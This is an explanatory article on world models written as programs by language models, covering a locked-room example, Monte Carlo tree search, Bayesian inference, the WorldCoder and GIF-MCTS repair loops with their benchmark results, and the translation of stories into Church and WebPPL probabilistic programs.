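# World Models Written as Programs by Language Models

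## What it means to write a world model as a program

A world model is anything that predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. Engineers build world models so that a robot or a game-playing system can predict the result of an action before taking it. Many of the best-known ones are neural networks, which learn from recorded experience and store what they learn as numerical weights. Since 2023 researchers have also asked large language models, which are neural networks that generate text and code, to write world models as ordinary computer programs. Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) called these programs code world models in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*. People can read such a program, run it against data and sometimes prove things about it, but it can still contain errors that are hard to notice.

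### A robot, a key and a locked door

Take a robot in a locked room with a key on the table. Here is a complete world model of the room in Python:

```python
def step(state, action):
    has_key, locked, outside = state
    if action == "take key":
        has_key = True
    if action == "turn key" and has_key:
        locked = False
    if action == "walk out" and not locked:
        outside = True
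    reward = 1 if outside else 0
    return (has_key, locked, outside), reward
```

The state is whatever the model keeps track of, here three yes-or-no facts. An action is something the robot can do, and there are three of these. The transition function is the code that turns a state and an action into a new state. The reward is a number that scores the outcome, 1 if the robot is outside and 0 otherwise. A trajectory is the record of states, actions and rewards as the robot acts, for example as it takes the key, turns it and walks out. Murphy (2024) writes each step as a tuple (s, a, r, s′) of state, action, reward and next state in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field.

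Working systems use programs with much the same structure. Dainese and colleagues ask the language model for a `step` function that returns the next state, the reward and a flag for the end of the episode. For games, *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) also requires functions that list the legal moves and work out what each player can see.

A planner is an algorithm that chooses actions by trying them out in a world model. In the locked room, it could run all 27 sequences of three actions and find the only one that ends outside. This soon becomes impractical as plans get longer, since twenty steps with three possible actions each give about 3.5 billion sequences.

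Monte Carlo tree search avoids this problem by exploring promising sequences more than the rest. In Murphy's description, the algorithm simulates many futures from the present state and stores them as a tree. At each state s in the tree, it picks the action a with the highest value of Q(s,a) + c√(log N(s) / N(s,a)). Here Q(s,a) is the average result of that action so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s,a) is the number of times the action has been tried there, and c sets how strongly the formula favours actions with few tries. When the algorithm reaches a state outside the tree, it adds the state and estimates its value, often by playing random moves from there. It then uses the result to update the averages along the path. Suppose that after twelve runs "take key" has been tried eight times and succeeded in half of them, while "turn key" and "walk out" have each been tried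 twice without success. With c = 1, "take key" scores 1.06 and the other two score 1.11, so the next run tries one of those two, even though neither has succeeded yet. When the runs are used up, the robot takes the action with the best average, observes the result and searches again. The search needs a world model that can restart from the same state thousands of times.

### Chance and hidden facts

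Now suppose the key slips one time in ten. One line of the program changes:

```python
    if action == "turn key" and has_key and random() < 0.9:
```

The call `random()` draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1, so this line unlocks the door nine times in ten. The same state and action can now lead to two different next states, and the transition function gives a probability distribution over them. A program that defines a distribution by making random choices is called a probabilistic program. Besides running it forwards, one can condition it on evidence, which means working out how an observed fact changes the probability of unobserved facts.

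For that the room needs a hidden fact. Let there be two identical-looking keys on the table, only one of which fits, and let the robot pick one at random. In the program this takes one more random draw at the start, plus the requirement that the key fits before the lock will open. The robot turns its key and the door stays locked. Either it has the wrong key, or it has the right one and the key slipped. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then rescales the results to sum to one:

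P(right key | still locked) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

Running the program gives the same answer. In 1,000 runs, the robot picks the right key about 500 times, and the turn fails in about 50 of those. The turn always fails in the other 500 runs, where the robot has the wrong key. Keeping only the runs that match the evidence, a failed turn, leaves about 550, and the robot has the right key in about 50 of them, or one in 11. After a second failed turn, the figure falls to one in 101.

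This room is partially observable because its state includes something the robot cannot see. The robot's belief is its probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything it has seen and done. Here the belief can be described by a single number, which goes from 1/2 to 1/11 to 1/101. The belief affects which key the robot should try next. After one failure, turning the same key again would open the door with probability 1/11 × 0.9, or about 0.08, while the other key would open it with probability about 0.82.

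Murphy explains that an agent that knows the world model and keeps its belief up to date has all it needs to act optimally, but that the exact computation is "wildly intractable" in general. Practical systems therefore draw samples. An inference function is code that takes an agent's observations and works out which hidden states are compatible with them. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) requires one for every card game or similar contest with hidden information. The function must return a complete game history that could have produced what a player has seen. A planner can then search from many such guesses instead of one known state.

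Chance also makes a program harder to check. In a deterministic world, one recorded transition that contradicts the program proves it wrong. A random world has no single right answer to compare the program's prediction with. Suppose the key slips twice in twenty turns. That result is only about twice as likely if the key slips one time in ten as if it slips one time in five, so twenty turns hardly settle which number belongs in the code. Dainese and colleagues' method assumes a deterministic and fully observable environment, and they give this difficulty with verification as a reason why randomness and hidden states would be a challenge for it.

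### Three places to put the language model

The oldest of the three arrangements does not need a language model. Engineers record trajectories and use them to train a neural predictor, a network that predicts outcomes directly. Dreamer, a series of systems that Murphy reviews, compresses what the agent sees into a compact internal state, predicts how that state will change, and trains the agent on the imagined futures. Its third version was the first system to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations, after 17 days of training. MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, predicts rewards, the value of positions and good moves instead of the picture on the screen. It runs tree search on those predictions. Neural predictors can work from raw images, which is a large advantage, but they are weak in situations that the training data did not cover, where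 a planner may act on unfounded predictions.

Another option is to ask a language model to predict each next step, such as what happens when the robot turns the key. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, describes a web agent that uses GPT-4o to predict the page a click would lead to. This takes no training and draws on what the language model has already learned about locks or websites. But errors build up. According to results the survey cites, language models identify the correct next state more than 75% of the time, but rarely pass 65% when tested on agreement with a whole procedure. Any step-by-step predictor has this problem, including a trained one. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a fifty-step forecast is right throughout only about 60% of the time. Searching this way is also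 slow, since a thousand runs of twenty steps would need 20,000 calls to the language model before the robot moved.

In a code world model, the language model writes the simulator once, and the simulator then runs without calling it. Li and colleagues describe the language model as the author of the world model, which consists of the code and the machine that executes it. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) presents a system that learns a Python simulator from its own interactions, and also distinguishes simulating a world from building a simulation of it. Dainese and colleagues report that their programs ran four to six orders of magnitude faster than a language model acting as the world model.

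Writing a world model as a program requires a person or a language model that can state the rules. Li and colleagues recommend code where the dynamics are fixed and expressible, as with game rules or software tools. For everyday common sense or the long tail of websites, they see no alternative to a language model's own predictions. They prefer training the model if there are enough trajectories and prompting it if there are not. A program also needs its input as symbols such as `locked`, which a camera does not supply. It gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

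Programs served as world models before language models could write them. In 2021, Das and colleagues presented AutumnSynth, which synthesised programs in a purpose-built language called Autumn and added a small state machine to account for hidden variables. The theory-based reinforcement learning of Tsividis and colleagues, from the same year, also learned world models in a restricted language. Tang and colleagues credit both methods as inspiration, but point out that both needed fairly complex search algorithms, which a language model that can write Python makes unnecessary.

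### What a program allows

The practical case for code is that people can do a few things with ten lines of Python that they cannot do directly with a million weights. The simplest is to read the code. Anyone who knows the room can read the program above and notice, for instance, that it has no way to lock the door again. Whether that is an error depends on the room.

One can also edit a single rule. If the key wears down and begins to slip one time in five, one can lower its probability of working from 0.9 to 0.8 and leave every other prediction unchanged. A neural predictor has no single weight for how often the key slips, so its engineers would normally have to collect new trajectories, train it further, and then check that its other predictions hadn't changed.

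A person can also test the program one rule at a time. Suppose the language model had left out `and has_key`, so that the door opens for a robot with empty hands. A planner using this program would produce a two-step plan, to turn the key and walk out, that fails in the real room. Recorded trajectories might not expose the mistake, because the faulty program reproduces all of them if the robot always picked up the key first. A person who has read the rule can write the missing test in one line, by calling `step` with an empty-handed robot and checking that the door stays locked. The same query can be run on a neural predictor, but a neural predictor has no readable rule to suggest which queries to try.

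Formal analysis goes further than testing because it covers every case. The original program has eight possible states and three actions, so a computer can run all 24 possible inputs to confirm that no action takes the robot from inside a locked room to the outside. A requirement like this is called a specification. Model checking automatically analyses all of a model's behaviours to decide whether a specification holds, or with what probability. With the slipping key, for example, the door stays locked after three turns of the right key with probability 0.001. Some AI safety proposals depend on a world model that people can check this way. However, the result is about the program, and it applies to what the program models only if the program is correct. Similarly, Lehrach and colleagues note that a planner using their generated game rules avoids illegal moves only if the rules are correct.

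### The other "code world model"

The name Code World Model also refers to something different, a neural network that predicts what code does. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) introduced this language model, which has 32 billion parameters. Its environment is the computer, where a state is the set of local variables in a running Python program and an action is the next line of code. Its training data include traces of more than 120 million Python functions. Given the `step` function above and the action "take key", it would predict in text that `has_key` becomes true after the fourth line, without running the code. Meta wanted the model to program better by learning what code does when it runs, and the team also hopes to trace code that no computer can execute as it stands.

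A Python interpreter executes the simulators that language models write, and it avoids the errors with text strings that a model makes when it predicts a program's output itself. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) tested Meta's model on CruxEval-O, a set of short Python programs, and it predicted 85.0% of the outputs correctly. Text strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. The model got every case right when Rahmani nested five operations on numbers, lists or other non-text data, but only 25% with five nested string operations. Rahmani attributes this to the way language models cut text into chunks, since a short sequence of characters may be one chunk on its own but part of different chunks inside a longer string.

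A third system that uses the name is *Code World Model* (2026), in which a coding agent keeps the state of a visual world in a persistent program and a neural video model draws what the viewer sees.

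## Learning a Python simulator by repair: WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS

Two systems from 2024 introduced the loop that most work on code world models still follows. A language model writes a simulator, and a computer runs it against recorded transitions. The model is then given some of the transitions the program got wrong and writes a corrected version. This step, called refinement, repeats until the program passes or the budget runs out. Tang and colleagues posted the first version of their system, WorldCoder, in February 2024. Dainese and colleagues independently arrived at the same idea with GIF-MCTS (Generate, Improve and Fix with Monte Carlo Tree Search) and ran most of their experiments that April and May. The two systems used versions of GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama 3. Models of late 2026 write far better code, so the scores below don't reflect what the method can do now.

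### Fit the data and expect to succeed

WorldCoder starts without a program and learns while it acts. The agent stores each step as a tuple (s, a, r, s′, c, d), which holds the usual state, action, reward and next state, plus the goal in words (c), such as "open the door", and whether the episode ended (d). Once this data set D holds at least ten steps, GPT-4 receives a random sample of them and writes two Python functions, T̂ and R̂, which are guesses at the real transition and reward rules.

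The program has to satisfy two constraints. First, it must reproduce every recorded step:

φ₁: for every (s, a, r, s′, c, d) in D, T̂(s, a) = s′ and R̂(c)(s, a, s′) = (r, d)

Second, it must make the goal look reachable from s₀, the state in which the episode began:

φ₂: for some actions a₁, …, aₙ and states s₁, …, sₙ, T̂(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) = sᵢ at every step i, and R̂(c)(sₙ₋₁, aₙ, sₙ) = (r, 1) with r > 0

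The 1 means that the episode is over, so a planner running the program must be able to find actions that end the episode with a positive reward. The plan doesn't have to work in the real environment. Tang and colleagues call this requirement optimism under uncertainty.

In the locked-room example, the robot might first try to turn the key and walk out with empty hands, and nothing happens. A program that always returns the state unchanged, with a reward of zero, fits these records perfectly but gives a planner no basis for choosing an action. It violates the second constraint because no plan in it gets the robot outside. GPT-4 must then write a program in which some plan succeeds, perhaps one where a robot holding the key can walk straight through the door. When the robot picks up the key and tries this, it can't get through. The new program therefore violates the first constraint, and the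 next version might require the robot to turn the key.

Optimism produces exploration because an optimistic plan either reaches the goal or includes a step that turns out differently from the program's prediction. A wrong prediction is a counterexample that rules out the current program and others like it. Random actions often produce only steps that the program already predicts, so they don't rule out any programs.

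Tang and colleagues show a complete run from Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. The agent had to pick up a box behind a locked door. From its first random moves, it learned only how to turn on the spot. The agent can't reach the box by turning alone, so GPT-4 made up a rule for moving forward, and the agent walked into the locked door. GPT-4 later guessed, also wrongly, that the agent could pick up a key by standing on it. Its next guess, that the agent could pick up an object from the square in front, was right. Towards the end, the agent learned that it couldn't pick up the box while still holding the key. The run took no more than 100 actions. The agent failed without the optimism constraint, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had not solved the task after 300 million steps.

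The final version of the paper also proves that the agent reaches the goal within L × (K + 1) actions, where L is the longest of the shortest paths between any two states. K is the size of the largest set of recorded steps in which each step rules out some program that all the others allow. The agent needs at most K counterexamples and takes at most L actions to find each one. The proof assumes that the true rules are among the candidate programs, that the planner is optimal and that the agent always has a program satisfying both constraints. GPT-4 can't guarantee the last assumption. For a language as general as Python, K could also be enormous, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why the method works than for predicting how many actions an agent will need.

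An earlier version of the theorem, which used the number of states instead of L, was about finding the correct world model. The final version makes a weaker claim, about reaching the goal, which an agent can do with a program that is wrong about everything off the agent's path. The Minigrid program that Tang and colleagues print opens a door for an agent carrying any object of the door's colour, even a ball instead of a key.

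### Which program to repair next

Repairs often fail, so after a few rounds there are several imperfect programs that could be repaired next. Always repairing the best one may use up the available calls on a mistake that the language model keeps failing to correct, while taking each program in turn wastes calls on hopeless ones. WorldCoder chooses which program to repair with an algorithm called REx, which Tang, Hu and colleagues describe in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (2024).

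REx treats the choice of which program to repair next as a bandit problem, in which a player must divide a limited number of pulls among slot machines with unknown odds. Each program is a machine, and each pull is a request to repair that program. The payout is 1 if the new program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Either way, the new program joins the collection as another machine.

Every program gets a score h between 0 and 1. In the REx paper, this is the share of tests passed. WorldCoder counts the recorded steps that the program reproduces, plus the episodes in which it makes the goal look reachable, and divides by the total number of steps and episodes. Episodes add to the count only if the program reproduces every step. With 50 steps and 5 episodes, a program that gets 44 steps right scores 44/55, or 0.8, even if it makes the goal look reachable in all 5 episodes.

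The chance that a repair will succeed is unknown, so REx represents it by a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. Beta(α, β) has the mean α / (α + β) and becomes narrower as α and β grow. A program with score h starts at

Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h))

where the constant C sets how much weight the score gets. Each failed repair adds 1 to the second number. After N failures, the mean is (1 + C·h) / (2 + C + N). (The paper prints 2C in this denominator, which doesn't follow from its own distribution.) To choose a program, the algorithm draws one random number from each distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw. This is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, and it picks each program as often as that program is likely to be the best choice.

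Dainese and colleagues give C = 5 as WorldCoder's value. A program that passes 60% of the tests then starts at Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 0.57, and one that passes 50% starts at Beta(3.5, 3.5), with a mean of 0.50. If these are the only two programs, the algorithm picks the first about 61% of the time. One failed repair moves the first program to Beta(4, 4), which ties the means at 0.50, and a second drops its mean below the other program's. After three failed repairs, it is at Beta(4, 6), with a mean of 0.40, but the algorithm still picks it about a third of the time.

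A repair can help even when it counts as a failure. If a repair raises the pass rate from 60% to 90%, the search becomes less likely to choose the old program again, because the new one still isn't perfect. But the new program starts with a Beta(5.5, 1.5) distribution, which has a mean of 0.79, and the search usually continues from that program.

Tang, Hu and colleagues compared REx with greedy, breadth-first and fixed-width repair on problems unrelated to world models. REx needed about half as many language model calls on hard competition programming problems, and between a half and a fifth as many on loop invariants, which are conditions used to prove that a program is correct. It saved no calls on easy programming problems. When allowed enough calls, it solved only modestly more problems than the alternatives, so most of its benefit is in reducing the number of calls.

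Other researchers have since adapted the algorithm. *PCBSchemaGen* (2026) generates code for circuit board designs with the same starting distribution and C = 5, but gives partial credit for a repair that improves the program without fully fixing it. *From Search to Policy* uses Thompson sampling to produce varied repair attempts while training a language model, so that the trained model needs no search later. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) criticizes methods like REx for using only a program's score. Its system also uses the content of each proposed edit and learns which edits are worth trying.

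### What WorldCoder learned

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. WorldCoder received the goal "win the game" and built its world model over the first 50 actions. This used about 400,000 tokens, the chunks of text that language model providers charge for, and cost about $15, paid once. Deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. WorldCoder could not solve very hard levels, with five or more boxes, but Tang and colleagues attribute this to the planner rather than the program.

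GPT-4's training data certainly included text about Sokoban, so Tang and colleagues also tested how well it could play using that knowledge alone. They used ReAct, a method in which the language model reasons about the situation and picks each action directly. It solved 15% of basic levels, give or take 8 points. The researchers then added to the game a pair of teleporters that stop working when a box blocks one of them, a rule that standard Sokoban doesn't have. WorldCoder learned the rule and used the teleporters to finish levels faster. The 2024 price is out of date. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a cost of about $2 for all its experiments, which included generated simulators for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

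Optimism made little difference in Sokoban because the game gives frequent rewards, whereas Minigrid gives its only reward at the end. Tang and colleagues arranged five Minigrid tasks, each adding something to the last: an empty room, a room with a key and a door, a new instruction to open the door, an instruction to fetch a ball, and the box behind the locked door. When a task introduced new objects, the agent needed some fresh experience to extend its transition function. The instruction to open the door changed only the goal, so the agent kept its transition function and, without further practice, wrote a new reward function under which the goal was reachable. Asking GPT-4 for a new reward function without checking that a plan could satisfy it worked surprisingly badly. When the agent had to start each task from nothing, it solved the harder ones only with the optimism constraint.

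For the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Tang and colleagues added a test of task planning in AlfWorld, a simulated household where a robot moves, heats and cools objects. The world model grew to more than 250 lines of Python. The agent typically needed about 20 exploratory steps to get its first reward, and later episodes led to small corrections, such as the rule that the robot can't take an object out of a closed container. Optimism was again necessary for any success, but it wasn't sufficient, and the planner also got a hand-designed hint, a partial reward for actions and states whose descriptions shared words with the goal.

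### Tree search over programs

In GIF-MCTS, the agent gets a written description of the environment and, in most cases, ten recorded trajectories, rather than collecting its own data. Five of the trajectories come from random actions and five from somewhat better play. The language model must turn this information into a Python class with a `step` function.

The search is the same kind that planners use to pick actions, but each node of the tree is a complete program and each branch is a request to the language model. There are three kinds of request. A generate request keeps the first few lines of a program and asks for a new continuation. Each level of the tree keeps two more lines, so the search tries several endings for the same early lines before it settles on one. An improve request shows the language model the whole program and one transition that the program predicted wrongly, and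 asks it to explain the mistake before rewriting the program. A fix request is for programs that crash, and it includes the error message.

A program that doesn't run scores zero, so the search would normally abandon it, even if the cause is a typo in otherwise sound code. GIF-MCTS therefore gives such a program a temporary value of 0.99, which nearly always forces a repair attempt, and lowers the value to zero over three failed attempts. The repair request was the most valuable of the three requests. When Dainese and colleagues removed it in a test with Llama 3, the return with discrete actions fell from 0.83 to 0.55.

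They measured each program in two ways. Accuracy compares its predictions with the N recorded transitions:

A = (1/N) · Σ (⅓·[next state correct] + ⅓·[reward correct] + ⅓·[end of episode correct])

Each bracket is 1 if the prediction matches and 0 if it doesn't. These are the same transitions that guide the search, so the number measures fit to known data. The second measure is how well a planner does when it uses the program:

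normalised return = (return with the program − return of random play) / (return with the real environment − return of random play)

If random play scores 20 points, planning in the real environment scores 120 and planning in the program scores 80, the normalised return is 0.6. It is negative if errors in the program make the planner score below random play.

Dainese and colleagues tested GIF-MCTS on a new benchmark of 18 environments from Gymnasium, a standard library for reinforcement learning. Six have discrete actions, such as moving left or right, and twelve have continuous ones, such as the forces on the joints of a simulated animal. For comparison, they wrote their own version of WorldCoder's repair algorithm, based on its first release, and gave both methods the same number of language model calls.

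| Language model | Method | Discrete: accuracy | Discrete: return | Continuous: accuracy | Continuous: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | GIF-MCTS | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | WorldCoder | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, 50 calls | GIF-MCTS | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B, 50 calls | WorldCoder | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

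GIF-MCTS outperformed WorldCoder in every comparison, although with GPT-4 Turbo and discrete actions the difference is well within the margin of error. Dainese and colleagues think it won because it tries more varied programs, while WorldCoder wrote one program and kept refining versions of it. That criticism applies less to the published REx, which keeps an empty program in its collection so that the language model can always start from scratch. Repair also mattered less on the easy environments than the method's name suggests. With GPT-4 Turbo and discrete actions, generate requests alone produced the best programs.

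The continuous results are worse than they look, because most recorded steps don't end the episode. A program can get every next state and every reward wrong and still score about 0.33 by predicting that the episode continues. Programs written with GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.33 or 0.34 on five of the twelve continuous environments. These environments run on a physics engine that the generated code could not call, and a few dozen lines of Python are a poor substitute. Dainese and colleagues suggest letting programs use a physics simulator and splitting a program into smaller functions that the language model can rewrite separately. A later system, PoE-World, builds its world models out of many small programs.

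### Why an accurate program can be a bad guide

Dainese and colleagues noticed that accuracy was always higher than return in these averages, unless the program was perfect. The averages for discrete actions understate the gap, because the accuracy of 0.91 covers six environments while the return of 0.81 covers only four. Accuracy on those four averages 0.98. Normalised return is undefined for the other two, Acrobot and Mountain Car, because planning in the real environment earned no more than random play. Most of the lost return comes from Blackjack, where an accuracy of 0.93 gave a return of 0.41. Blackjack deals cards at random, which violates the method's assumption that the world is deterministic.

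The game Read to Fight Monsters shows this more clearly. The player faces two monsters from different teams and finds two items. A written manual gives each monster's team, which item beats which monster, and which team to defeat. Dainese and colleagues simplified the game by using the same manual every time and stopping the monsters from moving. With ten calls to GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS wrote a program with an accuracy of 0.71 and a return of only 0.31. With 50 calls, it reached 1.00 on both. WorldCoder's algorithm, also with 50 calls, reached an accuracy of 0.64 and a return of −0.06, slightly worse than random play.

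Dainese and colleagues' main explanation is that programs often mispredict terminal states, the ones that end an episode. These are rare in the recordings, and successful endings are rarer still, but they are where the reward is. Suppose an episode has twenty steps and the last one wins the game. A program that predicts every next state correctly but misses the final reward and the end of the episode gets only two of its sixty predictions wrong, for an accuracy of 0.97. A planner that uses this program finds no reward to aim for. The recordings may also miss parts of the environment, in which case a planner can reach situations that no test covered.

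A written description can fill some of these gaps. In a further test on the monster game, Dainese and colleagues used only ten trajectories, all ending in defeat. GPT-4 Turbo still wrote a program that correctly predicted the reward for winning, because the explanation was in the manual. The program also scored 100% on the original recordings.

A program can also be more useful for planning than its accuracy suggests. In four of the twelve continuous environments, the programs from GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on return than on accuracy. In Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target, the accuracy was 0.42 and the return 0.88. Planning mainly requires knowing which actions are better than others, and a program can rank them well even if its predicted positions are slightly off and so count as wrong. Accuracy on recorded steps is therefore a poor guide to usefulness, because it gives a rare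 step that decides the game the same weight as any other and can penalise errors that make no difference to the plan.

Later work on the same benchmark supports this. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed recordings with two testing agents. One writes unit tests from the description, and the other plays in the generated environment to look for problems such as unreachable goals. The tests adapt to each program's errors. With discrete actions, its accuracy was almost the same as that of GIF-MCTS (about 0.92 against 0.91), but its return across the whole benchmark was 0.13 higher.

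### Little data and fast simulation

Ten trajectories of at most 100 steps contain at most 1,000 transitions, while benchmarks designed to test learning from little data typically allow 100,000. So few transitions can be enough to write a program because the language model gets most of the rules from the description and uses the transitions mainly to check them.

Dainese and colleagues also trained a conventional method on the same recordings for comparison. Conservative Q-Learning, or CQL, is a reinforcement learning method that learns from stored data and gives low ratings to actions the data doesn't cover. Results with discrete actions were mixed, though they conclude that code world models compare favourably with CQL there. The programs from GPT-4 Turbo did better in Taxi, scoring −409 against −740, and slightly better in Blackjack, while CQL was ahead in Cart Pole and Acrobot. The two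 tied in Mountain Car, and CQL's run failed in another environment. With continuous actions, CQL won in ten of the twelve environments. In Walker2d, a simulation of a walking figure, it scored 278 against 12. CQL also overfitted badly on so little data and did worse than random play in Pendulum, so more recordings would probably shift the comparison further in its favour.

The clearest advantage of code is speed. Dainese and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to predict the next state directly in three of the environments and compared its speed with that of the generated programs. In Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, the language model took 2.2 seconds per step and the program took 0.00005 seconds. Their planner ran 25 simulations of up to 100 steps before every move, which would take up to about an hour and a half with the language model and an eighth of a second with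 the program. In Humanoid, whose state is a list of 376 numbers, GPT-4 Turbo took almost two and a half minutes per prediction and the program took 0.0001 seconds. None of the language model's predictions in the three environments were accurate. The Humanoid program also performed poorly, with an accuracy of 0.43 and a return of 0.01.

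## Turning descriptions in words into probabilistic programs

WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS check their programs against recorded transitions. Often the only evidence is a few sentences about what happened, yet people still draw sensible conclusions from them. Several groups have tried to reproduce this ability by having a language model turn the sentences into a probabilistic program. Most of these programs describe how a situation could have come about and have no `step` function. A separate inference engine then conditions them on the evidence to predict something not yet observed, such as the result of the next match.

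### Sentences as code

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand et al., 2023) uses the language model mainly to translate. Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on code, turns each sentence into a line of Church, a probabilistic programming language. Church's inference engine then does the reasoning. A line can define a new concept, state an observation as a condition, or pose a query.

The paper's first example is a tug-of-war tournament with a world model that Codex receives ready-made. A compact version looks like this:

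```scheme
(define strength (mem (lambda (player) (gaussian 50 20))))
(define laziness (mem (lambda (player) (uniform 0 1))))
(define (pull player)
  (if (flip (laziness player)) (/ (strength player) 2) (strength player)))
(define (won-against team-1 team-2)
  (> (sum (map pull team-1)) (sum (map pull team-2))))
```

A player's strength is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Laziness is the chance that the player pulls at half strength in a given match. `mem` makes Church store both values, so a player's strength stays the same throughout the tournament.

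A friend reports that Josh beat Lio, then beat Alex, and then beat the two of them together. Would a newcomer called Gabe beat Josh? In Church, the three reports and the question become:

```scheme
(condition (won-against '(josh) '(lio)))
(condition (won-against '(josh) '(alex)))
(condition (not (won-against '(lio alex) '(josh))))
(query (won-against '(gabe) '(josh)))
```

One can approximate the answer by hand by ignoring laziness and the team match. Four players can rank in 24 orders of strength, all equally likely at the start. Josh ranks above both Lio and Alex in 8 of them, and Gabe ranks above Josh in 2 of those 8, so Gabe wins with probability 2/8, or 25%. Church simulates tournaments and keeps only those that match the conditions, as in the example with the two keys. With the full model and 1,000 simulated tournaments, Wong and colleagues got 23.90%. A sample of that size has a margin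 of error of almost 3 percentage points, so the decimals mean little.

Suppose Gabe does beat Josh. Church's estimate of Gabe's strength falls if the friend adds that Josh tends to slack off, and rises if the friend says that Josh is rarely lazy. The answers are consistent with each other because they all come from the same model.

The translation adds numbers that the speaker never gave. Codex turned "pretty strong" into a strength above 60, "real slackers" into a laziness above 0.9, and "several of the faculty" into at least three people. Under the prior, a strength above 60 puts a player in the top 31%, with an expected strength of 73. A threshold of 70 would have meant the top 16% and an expected strength of 81. Either is a fair reading of "pretty strong", but the choice affects every later answer. The translation also loses information. The friend's phrase "even working as a team" hints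 that Lio and Alex cooperated well, but the program has no variable for cooperation. The paper uses these examples as illustrations and doesn't measure how often Codex translates correctly.

### A new program for each question

A person had to decide in advance that strength and laziness are what matter in tug-of-war. If the friend mentions that Gabe has hurt his shoulder, the program can't represent the injury. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) has the language model decide what matters too. Its model synthesis architecture uses Llama 3.1 70B to write a small program for each story and its questions in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language.

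The language model first translates the observations and questions into code that calls functions it has not yet defined. For example, a sentence about a canoe race becomes `condition(lost({team1: ['fey', 'ollie'], team2: ['lane', 'jamie'], race: 1}))`. The language model then explains in ordinary words which variables matter, how much they vary and what depends on what. It writes eight versions of this explanation, scores them using a separate prompt, and keeps the best. Then it writes a WebPPL program that defines every function the translation used. The system accepts the first program that runs and returns answers, which WebPPL computes by the same simulate-and-discard method as Church.

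The choice of variables therefore depends on how a language model evaluates a text. The design allows for several candidates at every stage, but the system sampled only one translation and one program in the experiments.

In one story, Kay pulls a shoulder muscle while winning the first match. The program for it contained rules that amount to this:

```javascript
var pulled_muscle = mem(function(athlete, match) { return flip(0.05) })
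var pull = hurt_earlier(athlete, match) ? 0.7 * strength(athlete)

: strength(athlete)
```

An athlete has a 5% chance of injury in each match and pulls 30% less hard afterwards. The language model made up both numbers, but anyone can see and change them. The helper function in the original code has "inclusive" in its name, which suggests that an injury already weakens the athlete in the match where it happens, whereas the description applies the effect only to later matches.

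Some invented assumptions have larger effects. For a canoe-racing program, the language model was told only that effort affects speed, but it also made effort depend on strength. The program set the chance of low effort at 5% for strong athletes, 20% for average ones and 80% for weak ones. If the three kinds are equally common, learning that someone didn't try hard raises the probability that they are weak from 33% to 76% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.05)).

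### Comparing the programs with people

Wong and colleagues tested the architecture on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story gives a few results, followed by eight questions: three about the athletes' strength, three about their effort or shooting accuracy in one match, and two about new matches. Some stories include a fluke, such as a single loss by an athlete who otherwise wins.

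| Experiment | What readers learn about the sport | Stories | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the variables and how they interact | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | Only the names of the main variables | 18 | 80 |
| 3 | As in 2, plus a new detail written by another person | 9 | 20 |

Participants gave five answers to each question to show how uncertain they were. The researchers compared these with answers from ten generated programs per story. They also asked Llama 3.1 70B the same questions without a program, once directly and once with step-by-step reasoning. In the first two experiments, they added programs written by hand.

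The generated programs matched people's answers about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other half. Llama alone matched them less closely in tug-of-war and canoe racing but about equally well in biathlon. It often gave too much weight to flukes. In one canoe story, an athlete's teams won once but usually lost. Llama rated the athlete strong, while most people rated the athlete weak. The gap was largest in the third experiment, where the details included energy drinks and lack of sleep. No hand-written program could compete there, because the researchers had written theirs before they knew which details would come up.

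The third experiment is also the smallest. The researchers picked its nine details from 81 submissions, keeping to single sentences about one athlete. The comparison with Llama 3.1 70B is weak evidence about newer models, and the researchers themselves expected reasoning models to do better, with or without a program. The stories have no true answers, so the experiment measures agreement with people rather than accuracy. A program that shares a common human bias would score well.

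The programs were also too much alike. People's judgements about canoe racing changed when the detailed description was missing, but the programs' answers hardly did. Wong and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's tendency to copy the examples in its prompt. The model also couldn't express that an injury affects later matches until they gave it an example of how to represent events in time.

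### One program or many

A probability from a generated program is only as reliable as the program. If one program gives Gabe a 24% chance and another gives 40%, a user needs a way to combine the estimates or choose between them. The Bayesian approach treats the program itself as unknown and assigns each candidate a probability.

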